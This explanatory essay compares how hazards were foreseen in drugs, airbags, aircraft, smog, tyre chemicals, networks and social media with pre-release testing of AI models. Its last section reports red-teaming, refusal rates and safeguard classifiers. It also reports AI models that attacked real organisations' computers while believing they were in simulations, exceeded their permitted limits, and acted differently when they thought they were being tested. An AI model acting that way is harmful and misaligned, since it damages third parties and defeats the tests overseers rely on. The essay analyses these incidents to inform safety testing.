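Japanese records help separate new discoveries from old suspicions, because companies there must list both confirmed and suspected risks when a drug is approved. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) compared the lists for 38 drugs at approval and eight years later. Companies had added 43 confirmed risks, 14 of which were originally listed as suspected, much as intussusception had been on RotaShield's label. The other 29 were new to the lists, though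 a better trial might have found some of them.

In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied a newer cohort of 52 cancer drugs, which the FDA approved on preliminary evidence between 2011 and 2020. Boxed warnings, safety notices and withdrawals affected at most 12 of them, or 23%. Counting every kind of safety action raises the share to 69%, with the first action coming after a median of 2.2 years. But most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the 69% can't be compared directly with their figure.

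Mooghali and colleagues also found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses where it already suspected a problem. The other drugs may also have similar risks that nobody has looked for.

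## Investigations of single failures in cars and aircraft

Counting injuries can show a regulator that a product is dangerous without showing why. Investigators take apart a failed airbag or fuselage to find the chain of physical steps that led to harm. Once they know those steps, they can work out which other units are at risk before those units fail. They can also judge whether a test could have set off the same steps before the product went on sale.

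### Takata's airbag inflators

An airbag inflator is a steel canister of solid propellant that burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. Around June 2000, the Japanese supplier Takata began making inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. By mid-2015 it had supplied about 87.3 million of these to carmakers in North America, according to IndustryWeek's *Takata Airbag Failures Caused by Design, Chemistry, Climate*. Some burst in crashes and threw steel fragments at the people in the car. At least ten people had died by early 2016, and the toll has risen since.

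Injury counts were a slow way to find this hazard, because a damaged inflator does nothing until the car crashes. Takata and outside laboratories therefore fired more than 220,000 inflators, many of them recovered from cars, and took apart more than 27,000. Blomquist, in *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, reviewed the results for NHTSA and described how the damage develops:

1. Moist air slowly gets past the inflator's seals. New propellant contains 0.05% to 0.12% water by weight, and the share rises over the years.
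2. At first, the booster charge that ignites the main propellant soaks up most of the moisture. Once the booster contains more than about 2% water, the main propellant absorbs moisture faster. In a hot car, the booster also releases some of its own.
3. When the main propellant contains more than about 0.1% to 0.2% water, daily heating and cooling makes small ammonium nitrate crystals merge into larger ones. This leaves pores between them.
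4. In a crash, the propellant should burn layer by layer from the surface. If it is porous, much of it burns at once, and gas builds up faster than the vents can release it. The steel housing bursts.

Blomquist estimated that an inflator takes between 6 and 25 years to become dangerous, depending on the vehicle and the climate. NHTSA divided the United States into zones and projected 6 to 9 years for the hottest and most humid states and 15 to 20 years for the coolest. Among inflators that Takata had apparently made correctly, the earliest known rupture came about 7.5 years after manufacture.

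The standard environmental tests also heated and cooled the inflators, but they dried the propellant. The hot phase drove moisture out, and the air in the cold phase was too cold to carry much back in. When laboratories sealed moisture in with the propellant and cycled it between just above freezing and 70–90°C, pores appeared after several cycles, and the damage was similar but not identical to that in old cars. A tester who started with damp propellant could therefore have produced similar damage much sooner than it appeared in cars.

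Takata had some reason to try this. According to its *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), Takata set a limit of 0.20% water before production so that the propellant would work properly in different conditions. That limit is the top of the range in which investigators later found damage. A variant of the propellant also had problems in moisture tests, so Takata changed that variant's limit and added a desiccant (a drying agent). In 2000 Takata gave a carmaker inaccurate results from validation tests, but those results concerned early failures and don't show that it knew about the slow damage.

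An airbag inflator ruptured in Switzerland in 2003, and Takata attributed this to too much propellant. After more ruptures in 2007, its engineers suspected moisture in the factory, then certain propellant lots, then a press that compacted the propellant too weakly. Each explanation implied a limited batch, so Takata recommended recalls by production date, but inflators made outside those dates later ruptured too. Some early inflators did have manufacturing faults. But it was not until May 2013 that a consultant calculated that a significant amount of moisture could seep into passenger inflators over long periods of heat and humidity. The first rupture that Takata attributed to this slow process followed in August.

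Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report*, which ten carmakers commissioned, found that a rupture required three conditions together: ammonium nitrate propellant without a desiccant, long exposure to repeated heating in the presence of moisture, and an inflator that let moisture in. With this explanation, NHTSA could extend the recalls to cooler states, where few inflators had yet become dangerous, without waiting for ruptures there to injure people.

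By the feasibility test, the slow damage was probably foreseeable, although it looks like a clear case of a delayed hazard. Takata knew that moisture mattered, and a laboratory could have sped up the damage with only a sealed container and a temperature chamber. But Takata would have had to realise that the usual test was drying the propellant, which is much easier to see in hindsight.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

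On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard, and the plane landed with the other 94 people aboard, according to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. The Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Jetliner's Damage Greater Than Suspected* reported that the aircraft had made 89,672 flights in 19 years. Each flight stretched and relaxed the cabin, as in the Comet.

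Boeing had expected cracks and designed the fuselage to survive them. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn and open a small flap that would let the pressure out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack well before it reached that length.

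In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) explains why neither protection worked. Boeing had overlapped the edges of the skin panels, then glued and riveted them. The glue came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until they used it. If it was too cold, condensation spoiled the bond, and if it got too warm, it began to set early. On the Aloha aircraft, salty moisture got into badly glued joints and corroded the metal, which forced the sheets apart and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks then grew from many neighbouring rivet holes. Each was hard to see, but they lay in a line and suddenly joined into a crack longer than 40 inches that ran past the straps.

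Boeing had pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designed for, without producing major cracks. The Aloha aircraft failed after about 60% as many cycles. The test section was new, well glued and in a dry laboratory, so more cycles would only have tested good joints further. Boeing also assumed that the biggest holes would come from a broken engine, so it had driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. The skin flapped open safely, as intended.

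After the accident, regulators relied more on damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that a structure already contains cracks, calculate how fast they will grow and schedule inspections to catch them in time. A 1991 American law required the FAA to make sure that airliners received special inspections, starting after their fourteenth year in service. From 1998, manufacturers of new designs had to show with full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking would not occur within the aircraft's planned life.

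Inspections work poorly if many cracks are too small to find until shortly before they join. A 2010 rule therefore requires manufacturers to set a maximum number of flights or flight hours for each large airliner model and to support that limit with evidence from tests and service. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond the limit, even if inspectors have found nothing wrong with it.

### The Boeing 787 battery

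The Boeing 787 entered service in 2011 with two large lithium-ion batteries of eight cells each. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing had expected a cell to vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed.

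If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of events in that time would have been

λ = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If the events were independent, the chance of two or more would have been

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) ≈ λ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0000135

or about 1 in 74,000. One could object that an airliner has many parts, and that two early failures of any of them would have attracted attention. But even if Boeing had made 1,000 estimates like this one, all of them correct, the chance of any part doing so badly would have been only about 1.3%. The model behind the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

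It is harder to say how far the true rate exceeded Boeing's prediction. Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, or 385 times the predicted rate. With so few events, the true rate could have been as low as one in about 146,000 hours at 95% confidence, still almost 70 times the prediction. The 52,000 hours were enough to refute Boeing's estimate, though by the rule of three, confirming it would have taken 30 million hours without an event.

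The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had already sold, none of which had failed. If all of them had run continuously for four years, they would have accumulated enough cell-hours to support Boeing's figure by the rule of three. But this calculation assumes that cells face the same conditions in aircraft as in factories, and changes in altitude, for instance, strain only the cells in aircraft. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two uses.

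Boeing also believed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to its neighbours. It based this mainly on a single test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The cell released smoke, and the others grew warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa ran the test at a typical flight temperature, not at the battery's maximum of 70°C, and did not electrically ground the battery's case, although it would be grounded in the aircraft.

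After the two failures, the NTSB repeated the nail test at 70°C, and all the cells overheated. Japanese investigators ran the test on three batteries. The failure spread in both batteries with grounded cases, including one tested at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one. So a few more nail tests on properly installed batteries would probably have exposed the danger before release, even if nobody could have measured how often short circuits would start.

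Investigators did not establish exactly what had started the short circuits, although the NTSB found that the manufacturing process could leave metal debris and wrinkles inside cells. Boeing was still able to correct the design by adding insulation between the cells and putting each battery in a steel enclosure that vents gas outside the aircraft. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* notes that a battery failed on another parked Japan Airlines 787 in January 2014, but only one cell vented and the enclosure contained it. An enclosure like this protects the aircraft even if nobody knows how often cells fail.

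### Downer's argument about airliners

Airliners have become extremely reliable, even though no feasible test can demonstrate the failure rates their critical systems must meet. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that engineers know these rates from long experience operating designs that change slowly.

Engineers test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole, often by assuming that duplicate parts fail independently. Downer objects that nobody can be sure a test includes every condition that matters. A small mismatch between the test and real flight may be harmless if a part only has to work for 1,000 hours, but it could invalidate a prediction about a billion hours, because testers are likely to have left out the conditions that cause such rare failures.

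The official forecasts have nevertheless usually turned out to be right. Downer argues that this is because new airliners closely resemble earlier ones, so makers and regulators can rely on the earlier aircraft's record. Engineers investigate every serious failure, correct the design and keep most of the rest unchanged so that the lesson still applies. They usually adopt radical technologies, such as electronic flight controls or composite materials, only after military aircraft have used them for decades.

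*737-Cabriolet* (2011), Downer's article on the Aloha accident, introduced the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold. Downer considers such accidents unavoidable and expects more of them in innovative designs. His *Rational Accidents* (2024) extends the argument to nuclear reactors and other technologies that could fail catastrophically. There are too few reactors, and their designs vary too much, to build up a record like that of airliners.

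Downer cites Concorde as evidence that a radical design sacrifices reliability. Only 14 of these supersonic airliners entered service, and one crashed in about 50,000 flights. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single crash leaves Concorde's true crash rate very uncertain. A type of airliner that averages one crash per million flights would still have about a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000. The 787 battery supports Downer's view better, since Boeing relied on a service record from a different use and was badly wrong.

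A more serious objection to his account of Aloha is that people knew about the weak joints before the accident. In 1987 Boeing proposed that airlines inspect a set of lap joints, including the one that later failed, but the FAA required inspections of only some of them. The NTSB named Aloha's maintenance programme as the probable cause and the FAA's limited requirement as a contributing cause. It also believed that the airline had enough information about the joints to act, according to *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* mentions a passenger who noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody.

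Downer answers that warnings stand out only in hindsight, and that engineers can't test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault. That is true when the list of possible faults is unlimited, but Boeing knew about this fault and could have tested a badly glued joint, just as GS Yuasa could have repeated its nail test. Airlines therefore learned some things from accidents that cheaper experiments could have revealed. Downer's argument that tests alone can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours still holds.

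Whether a design is similar to an older one is also a matter of judgement. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer points out that regulators cannot define exactly what counts as a light modification, and that manufacturers have a lot of money riding on the decision. Earlier 737s had flown for decades, but their record provided no evidence about the 737 MAX's new flight-control software. Downer considers the MAX crashes avoidable.

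If a product's design changes every few months, as with many AI models, the record of earlier versions applies to a new one only as far as the designs are similar. Having many users doesn't solve this when a failure takes a long time to develop. If Takata had redesigned its inflators every three months, the first well-made one to burst would have been 30 versions out of date. Engineers could have learned little about the newest version from that inflator's age at failure unless they knew the mechanism and could check whether the new design still let moisture in.

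Developers of such products could keep the most critical parts unchanged for longer, or change one part at a time so that the other parts' track record still applies. Both options require giving up or delaying some improvements, as aircraft manufacturers did for decades with composite materials. A developer unwilling to wait has more reason to add protection that works even if the estimated failure rate is wrong, like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery.

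## Measurements of whole systems: hazards that many users create together

Takata's inflators and the 787's batteries failed one at a time, so engineers could look for the cause by taking a failed unit apart. They could not have explained smog by taking a car apart, because the harm, like that from flushed wipes, depended on how many other people were using the product. Finding such a hazard requires working out how the units affect one another, building a small version of the system, or measuring the real one.

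### Los Angeles smog

Los Angeles County had about 2 million cars in 1953, twice as many as ten years earlier, according to a letter from county supervisor Kenneth Hahn (1953) to the Ford Motor Company. A layer of warm air often trapped pollution in the cooler air near the ground. The county's first controls cut sulphur dioxide and industrial dust to below their 1940 levels, but the smog remained. It stung people's eyes, damaged crops and cracked rubber.

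Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began studying the smog in 1948. Caltech's *Fifty Years of Clearing the Skies* describes how researchers exposed spinach, oats and other sensitive crops to about 50 compounds that might be in the air. None caused the typical smog damage, which appeared only when they mixed ozone with certain hydrocarbons, the compounds that make up petrol. On bad days the air contained 0.5 parts per million of ozone, twenty times as much as country air. Haagen-Smit estimated that several thousand tons must be forming each day, but nobody knew of a source for that much ozone.

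By the end of 1950 he had concluded that sunlight was driving the reactions, as Haagen-Smit (1950), in *The Air Pollution Problem In Los Angeles*, reported. He later mixed measured amounts of hydrocarbon and nitrogen dioxide, shone artificial light on them, and judged how much ozone had formed partly by how fast it cracked rubber. The process has three steps:

1. Car engines release nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons.
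2. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom.
3. The oxygen atom attacks the hydrocarbons, and the reactions that follow produce ozone, haze and substances that irritate the eyes.

*The Control of Air Pollution in Los Angeles* (Haagen-Smit, December 1954) showed that exhaust forms ozone only within a limited range of concentrations. Exhaust from a cruising car had to mix with about 600 times its volume of air to reach that range, so an instrument at the exhaust pipe would have found no ozone. A lone car's exhaust would pass through the range as it dispersed, but the reaction took hours in the laboratory, and by then the gases would have been too dilute. In Los Angeles, a layer of warm air trapped the exhaust from millions of cars and kept the whole basin within the range.

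Inside that range, the amount of ozone was proportional to the product of the two ingredients:

ozone = k × hydrocarbons × nitrogen dioxide

where k is a constant. If both ingredients rise by 20%, ozone rises by 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If cars were the only source of both, doubling the traffic would quadruple the ozone. In fact, the oil industry also released about 250 tons of hydrocarbons a day, compared with about 1,000 tons from car exhaust.

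Hahn had asked Ford whether it was working on ways to reduce exhaust gases. In March 1953, a member of the company's news department replied that the gases "are dissipated in the atmosphere quickly" and that Ford had therefore done no experiments on eliminating them. The reply reasonably described one car on an empty road, but dilution allowed the exhaust of many cars to form ozone.

The oil refineries hired Abe Zarem of the Stanford Research Institute, who blamed ozone seeping down from the stratosphere. Haagen-Smit's measurements made this very unlikely, because ozone rose after sunrise, peaked in the early afternoon and almost disappeared at night. The warm layer that trapped the smog would also have kept out air from above. Haagen-Smit and Fox then produced ozone from real exhaust (*Automobile Exhaust and Ozone Formation*, 1955). The Air Pollution Foundation's *Final Report* (1961) concluded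 that vehicle exhaust was the only remaining cause of the smog. California required the first emission controls on new cars from 1963 and catalytic converters from 1975.

A chemist with a flask, a lamp and some rubber could probably have run the decisive experiment years earlier, but people knew city smog as a product of coal smoke and sulphur, so they had little reason to try it. Los Angeles smog is a good example of a hazard that mass use both created and revealed, unless somebody was already running similar tests on polluted air.

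After 1950, other cities could have foreseen this kind of smog. In 1954, Haagen-Smit warned that nitrogen oxides were increasing by 4% to 5% a year, and that the smog might return in ten or twenty years even if controls on hydrocarbons worked. Ozone in the Los Angeles basin peaked at 0.58 ppm in 1970, and by then the number of cars had doubled again.

### Tyre dust and coho salmon

Ozone also attacks tyres. In the 1960s manufacturers introduced an additive called 6PPD, which protects the rubber by reacting with ozone, according to *6PPD and 6PPD-Q Induce Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The reaction produces another chemical, 6PPD-quinone. Tyres shed particles containing it as they wear, and rain washes the particles into streams.

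From the 1990s, biologists in the Pacific Northwest recorded coho salmon dying after storms before they could spawn. In the worst-affected streams, more than 90% of the adults could die in a year, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon*. Researchers first linked the deaths to traffic and then to tyre rubber. In December 2020, a team led by Zhenyu Tian of the University of Washington identified 6PPD-quinone as the cause, using techniques that did not exist when the search began, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound.

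Tian (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, reported that 0.8 micrograms of 6PPD-quinone per litre killed half the coho salmon, and that road runoff and affected creeks contained up to 19 micrograms per litre. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone* reports that better measurements soon lowered the lethal concentration to 0.095 micrograms per litre. It also reports that tyres lose an average of 0.81 kilograms per person per year and contain 0.4% to 2% 6PPD, the additive that 6PPD-quinone forms from. Each person's tyres therefore shed roughly 3 to 16 grams of 6PPD a year, spread over every road they use, so it takes heavy traffic to poison a stream.

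But unlike smog, the poison doesn't depend on the number of cars, so a test with a few fish in a tank could have shown the danger. As with thalidomide, the test would have needed the right species. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly use, are at least a hundred times less sensitive than coho, according to *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*. Even the closely related chum salmon showed no symptoms when researchers exposed them to tyre particles.

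A manufacturer in the 1960s would have had to test what 6PPD turns into as well as 6PPD itself. That was reasonable to expect, since 6PPD was added to tyres to react with ozone. Choosing coho salmon as the test species would have been largely luck, unless the company had tested worn tyre rubber on a range of local fish.

Replacing 6PPD is now difficult. In January 2026, Terra Daily reported on a trial in which fishing groups accused 13 tyre makers of harming protected fish. The companies argued that the additive is essential to tyre safety.

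### The internet's congestion collapse

In October 1986, data transfer between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced the drop to the way computers retransmitted data they treated as lost.

Computers divide data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If the sender hears nothing within a certain time, it sends the packet again. This works well on a quiet network, but on a busy one it can set off a chain of events:

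1. Someone starts a large file transfer, and packets begin to queue at the gateways, the machines that connect one network to another.
2. Packets take longer to arrive, so some senders reach their time limit before an acknowledgement comes back.
3. Those senders transmit second copies of packets that are still waiting in the queue. The copies make the queue longer, and more senders reach their time limits.
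4. The gateways run out of memory and discard packets, which the senders then have to transmit again.
5. The network is soon carrying several copies of each packet and very little new data.

Jacobson described the queue with a simple equation:

Lᵢ = N + γ × Lᵢ₋₁

Lᵢ is the average length of the queue in one short interval, and N is how much new traffic adds to it. γ measures how much of the previous interval's queue carries over, including the repeat transmissions it causes. If γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 2N. If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially. On a lightly loaded network γ is close to zero, so a successful test would not show what happens under heavy load.

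The usual time limit was twice the average round-trip time. According to Jacobson, this limit could cope with loads of up to 30% of the network's capacity. At 75%, the load during a later collapse, round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen.

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the senders' software. A sender now began with a single packet and increased the amount in transit as acknowledgements came back. It set its time limit for an acknowledgement using the variation in round-trip times as well as the average. If a packet went missing, the sender treated the loss as a sign of congestion, halved the amount of data it allowed in transit, and then slowly increased it again.

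Jacobson tested the halving rule on four pairs of computers sharing one slow link. About 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats without the rule, compared with 89 of 8,281 with it. The solution is still in use, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*.

The collapse was foreseeable, because Nagle (1984) had described the same chain of events 33 months earlier in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (RFC 896) and called it "congestion collapse". Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network connected only four sites but was heavily loaded at busy times. He and his colleagues had deliberately made that network collapse and found that it stayed collapsed.

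Nagle also explained that most ARPANET users had not seen the problem because their network had plenty of spare capacity and its switches could hold back computers that sent too much. He warned that this protection was not enough now that other kinds of network were joining the ARPANET, and that giving the gateways more memory would only delay a collapse and make it worse.

RFC 706 was about a single faulty computer, but Nagle showed that many computers following the normal rules could together disable a network. This scale-created hazard was foreseeable by 1984. Four sites were enough to reveal it because the danger depended on traffic relative to capacity rather than directly on the number of users. The internet had only about 10,000 users when it collapsed. Its engineers could have overloaded a small test network before then, as Nagle had done.

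### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. It attacked two common types of machine running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It entered through a debugging feature in a mail program, a programming error in a service that gave information about users, and easily guessed passwords, a weakness RFC 602 had warned about in 1973. A common estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, although nobody made an exact count.

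Shared software made such a large outbreak possible. Suppose 1,000 computers each have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If every computer runs different software, about ten will have a flaw, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If they all run the same program, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but one attack can disable every machine only if they all run the same program.

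An engineer could have found each flaw by examining one computer. To see how far an attack might spread, the engineer would also have needed to know how many machines ran the same software and how they were connected.

The worm did most of its damage by overloading computers with copies of itself. Each new copy checked whether another was already running, but Morris made about one in seven stay whatever the answer, so that administrators could not keep the worm out by faking a reply. This rule would leave about one extra copy on a computer that received seven attempts in a small test network, and about 100 on a computer that received 700. Morris could have discovered the problem on an isolated network, but only by running the worm long enough, or on enough machines, for the attempts to accumulate.

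### Social media

To test the effect of social media, a researcher can pay one student to stop using it and see whether the student feels better. But the student's friends will still use it to share news and arrange parties. The experiment may miss much of the effect, because quitting alone is different from living in a community where nobody uses the service.

Facebook's early history allowed economists to compare whole communities. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national student health survey that had more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. In its simplest form, their estimate was

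effect = (change at colleges that gained access) − (change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same)

Comparing changes in mental health removes the effect of lasting differences between colleges, which matters because more selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier. Subtracting the second change removes influences that affected students everywhere, such as a weak economy. The remainder is Facebook's effect, if mental health at the two groups of colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

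Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculated that this was equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus. The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including any students who suffered because others had joined.

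People can accept this estimate and still disagree about whether the effect is large. The effect would move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. If half the students had access to Facebook, that access would explain less than 0.2% of the variation between them. But an increase of 2 percentage points would mean 20,000 more cases of depression for every million students.

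The broader conclusion is more doubtful. Braghieri and colleagues calculated, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. But *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early service had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode also rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, when most colleges had already had Facebook for years. Later features or earlier exposure in childhood might explain this rise, but the college data can't show whether they do. Braghieri and colleagues also did not weigh the harm against benefits such as easier contact with distant friends.

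*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured what students would pay or accept to change who used TikTok and Instagram. In 2023 experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, the researchers asked users to value a four-week break in three situations. The answers could lead to real offers, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

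| Situation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student quits after the researchers have asked other participants at the university to quit for payment | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

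60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit, but an experiment that only asked students to quit alone would have suggested that both apps made their users better off. The gap between the first and last rows is an estimate of the cost of being left out. Compared with a campus where nobody had TikTok, being the only student without it for four weeks would feel like losing about $79 (55 + 24). For Instagram, the figure is $53.

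*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that non-users were willing to pay even more than users, on average, for everyone to quit. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people don't use to socialise. Students placed a positive value on having those apps exist, so the result for TikTok and Instagram was probably not just due to a dislike of technology companies or to the method.

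The exact sums are less certain. Only about half the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen for others to quit. Participants thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening, so some may not have taken the question seriously. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out, which might exaggerate what they would miss. The experiment also measured preferences, so it can't show how much depression social media causes.

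Facebook could have tested its effect on mental health during its first two years, when it was admitting colleges in stages because its servers had limited capacity. If it had chosen the next colleges by lottery and surveyed students at those still waiting, it would have had a fair comparison between whole communities. The trial would have needed many colleges, because the effect was small. By the spring of 2008, the health survey had collected all the responses that Braghieri and colleagues used in the results they published 14 years later.

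## Pre-release tests of AI models: what they can find and what comes too early for them

Facebook's effect on mental health depended on whole colleges using it. But if an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, one capable user is enough to cause harm. The model would have this ability before release, so developers can test for it directly.

### The main kinds of test

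Capability tests measure the most that a model can do. Testers set it tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a program, and count how many it completes. They often switch off the model's safeguards first to find out what a user could achieve by getting around them.

OpenAI uses such tests to rate how dangerous a model's abilities are. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra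 Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with protections that included stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its saved versions.

In red-teaming, testers pose as attackers and try to get forbidden outputs from the model, for example by disguising a dangerous request as fiction. A simpler version uses a fixed list of prompts. BioTIER, a test from the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, mixes harmless biology questions with high-risk ones and others whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

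If refusals were independent, a user who asked GPT-5.6 Sol three high-risk questions would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.66³). The model may instead always refuse some questions and always answer others, but a malicious user can keep looking for the ones it answers. The refusal rate also doesn't show how much an answer would help that user.

Trials of safeguards test the protections around a model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. Testing both forms can show how much the safeguards reduce what a user can obtain. Anthropic's later *Claude Fable 5.2*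 describes safeguards that pass many flagged questions to less capable models. Testers of such a system need to count the harmless questions it diverts as well as the dangerous ones it misses.

Waiting for mass use would be a dangerous way to find these abilities. If one user in 100 million wanted to build a weapon, a billion users would include ten such people, and the developer might learn what the model could do only after one of them had succeeded. Copies of a model are also identical, so an ability found in one exists in all of them. People, by contrast, differ so much that testing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on one healthy volunteer would have revealed almost nothing about the rare clots it caused in others.

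### What a clean result leaves open

OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that not having observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. One reason is that testers look only for problems they have thought of.

In 2026 several Claude models attacked real organisations' computers during security exercises that were supposed to be simulations. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not anticipated them in its pre-release testing. Its tests had never included a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

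Anthropic then built such an exercise, in which a model could succeed only by going beyond those limits. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time.

At a rate of 80%, two runs would have a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 real test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and only six of them, about 1 in 23,500, led to break-ins. The behaviour was probably rare mainly because the circumstances that led to it were rare. A few runs of the right exercise would have exposed the hazard, so it was foreseeable by the feasibility test, although Anthropic designed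 that exercise with the benefit of hindsight.

Testers may also fail to get a model to perform at its best, a problem called under-elicitation. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, but users who make a million attempts should expect about 1,000 successes. Rare successes matter most when a user can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked, as with many cyberattacks. But a user with 1,000 recipes for a biological weapon might have no safe or practical way to find the one that works. Users can also combine a model with tools and other models that the testers never tried.

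A third limit is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an example from a much simpler system. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms still began to reproduce faster. They had evolved to recognise the test environment, where the inputs were always the same, and to stop reproducing there.

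Volkswagen's diesel cars likewise kept their emissions low only when their software recognised a test. No engineer writes such a rule into AI models, but they can reason about their surroundings, and testers now measure how often they recognise a test. In Anthropic's new exercise, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The newer models' 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would harm a real target.

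During the real incident, however, Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the incident with different evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which polluted less when they detected a test, a model that behaves worse when it believes it is being tested can do real damage if it is mistaken.

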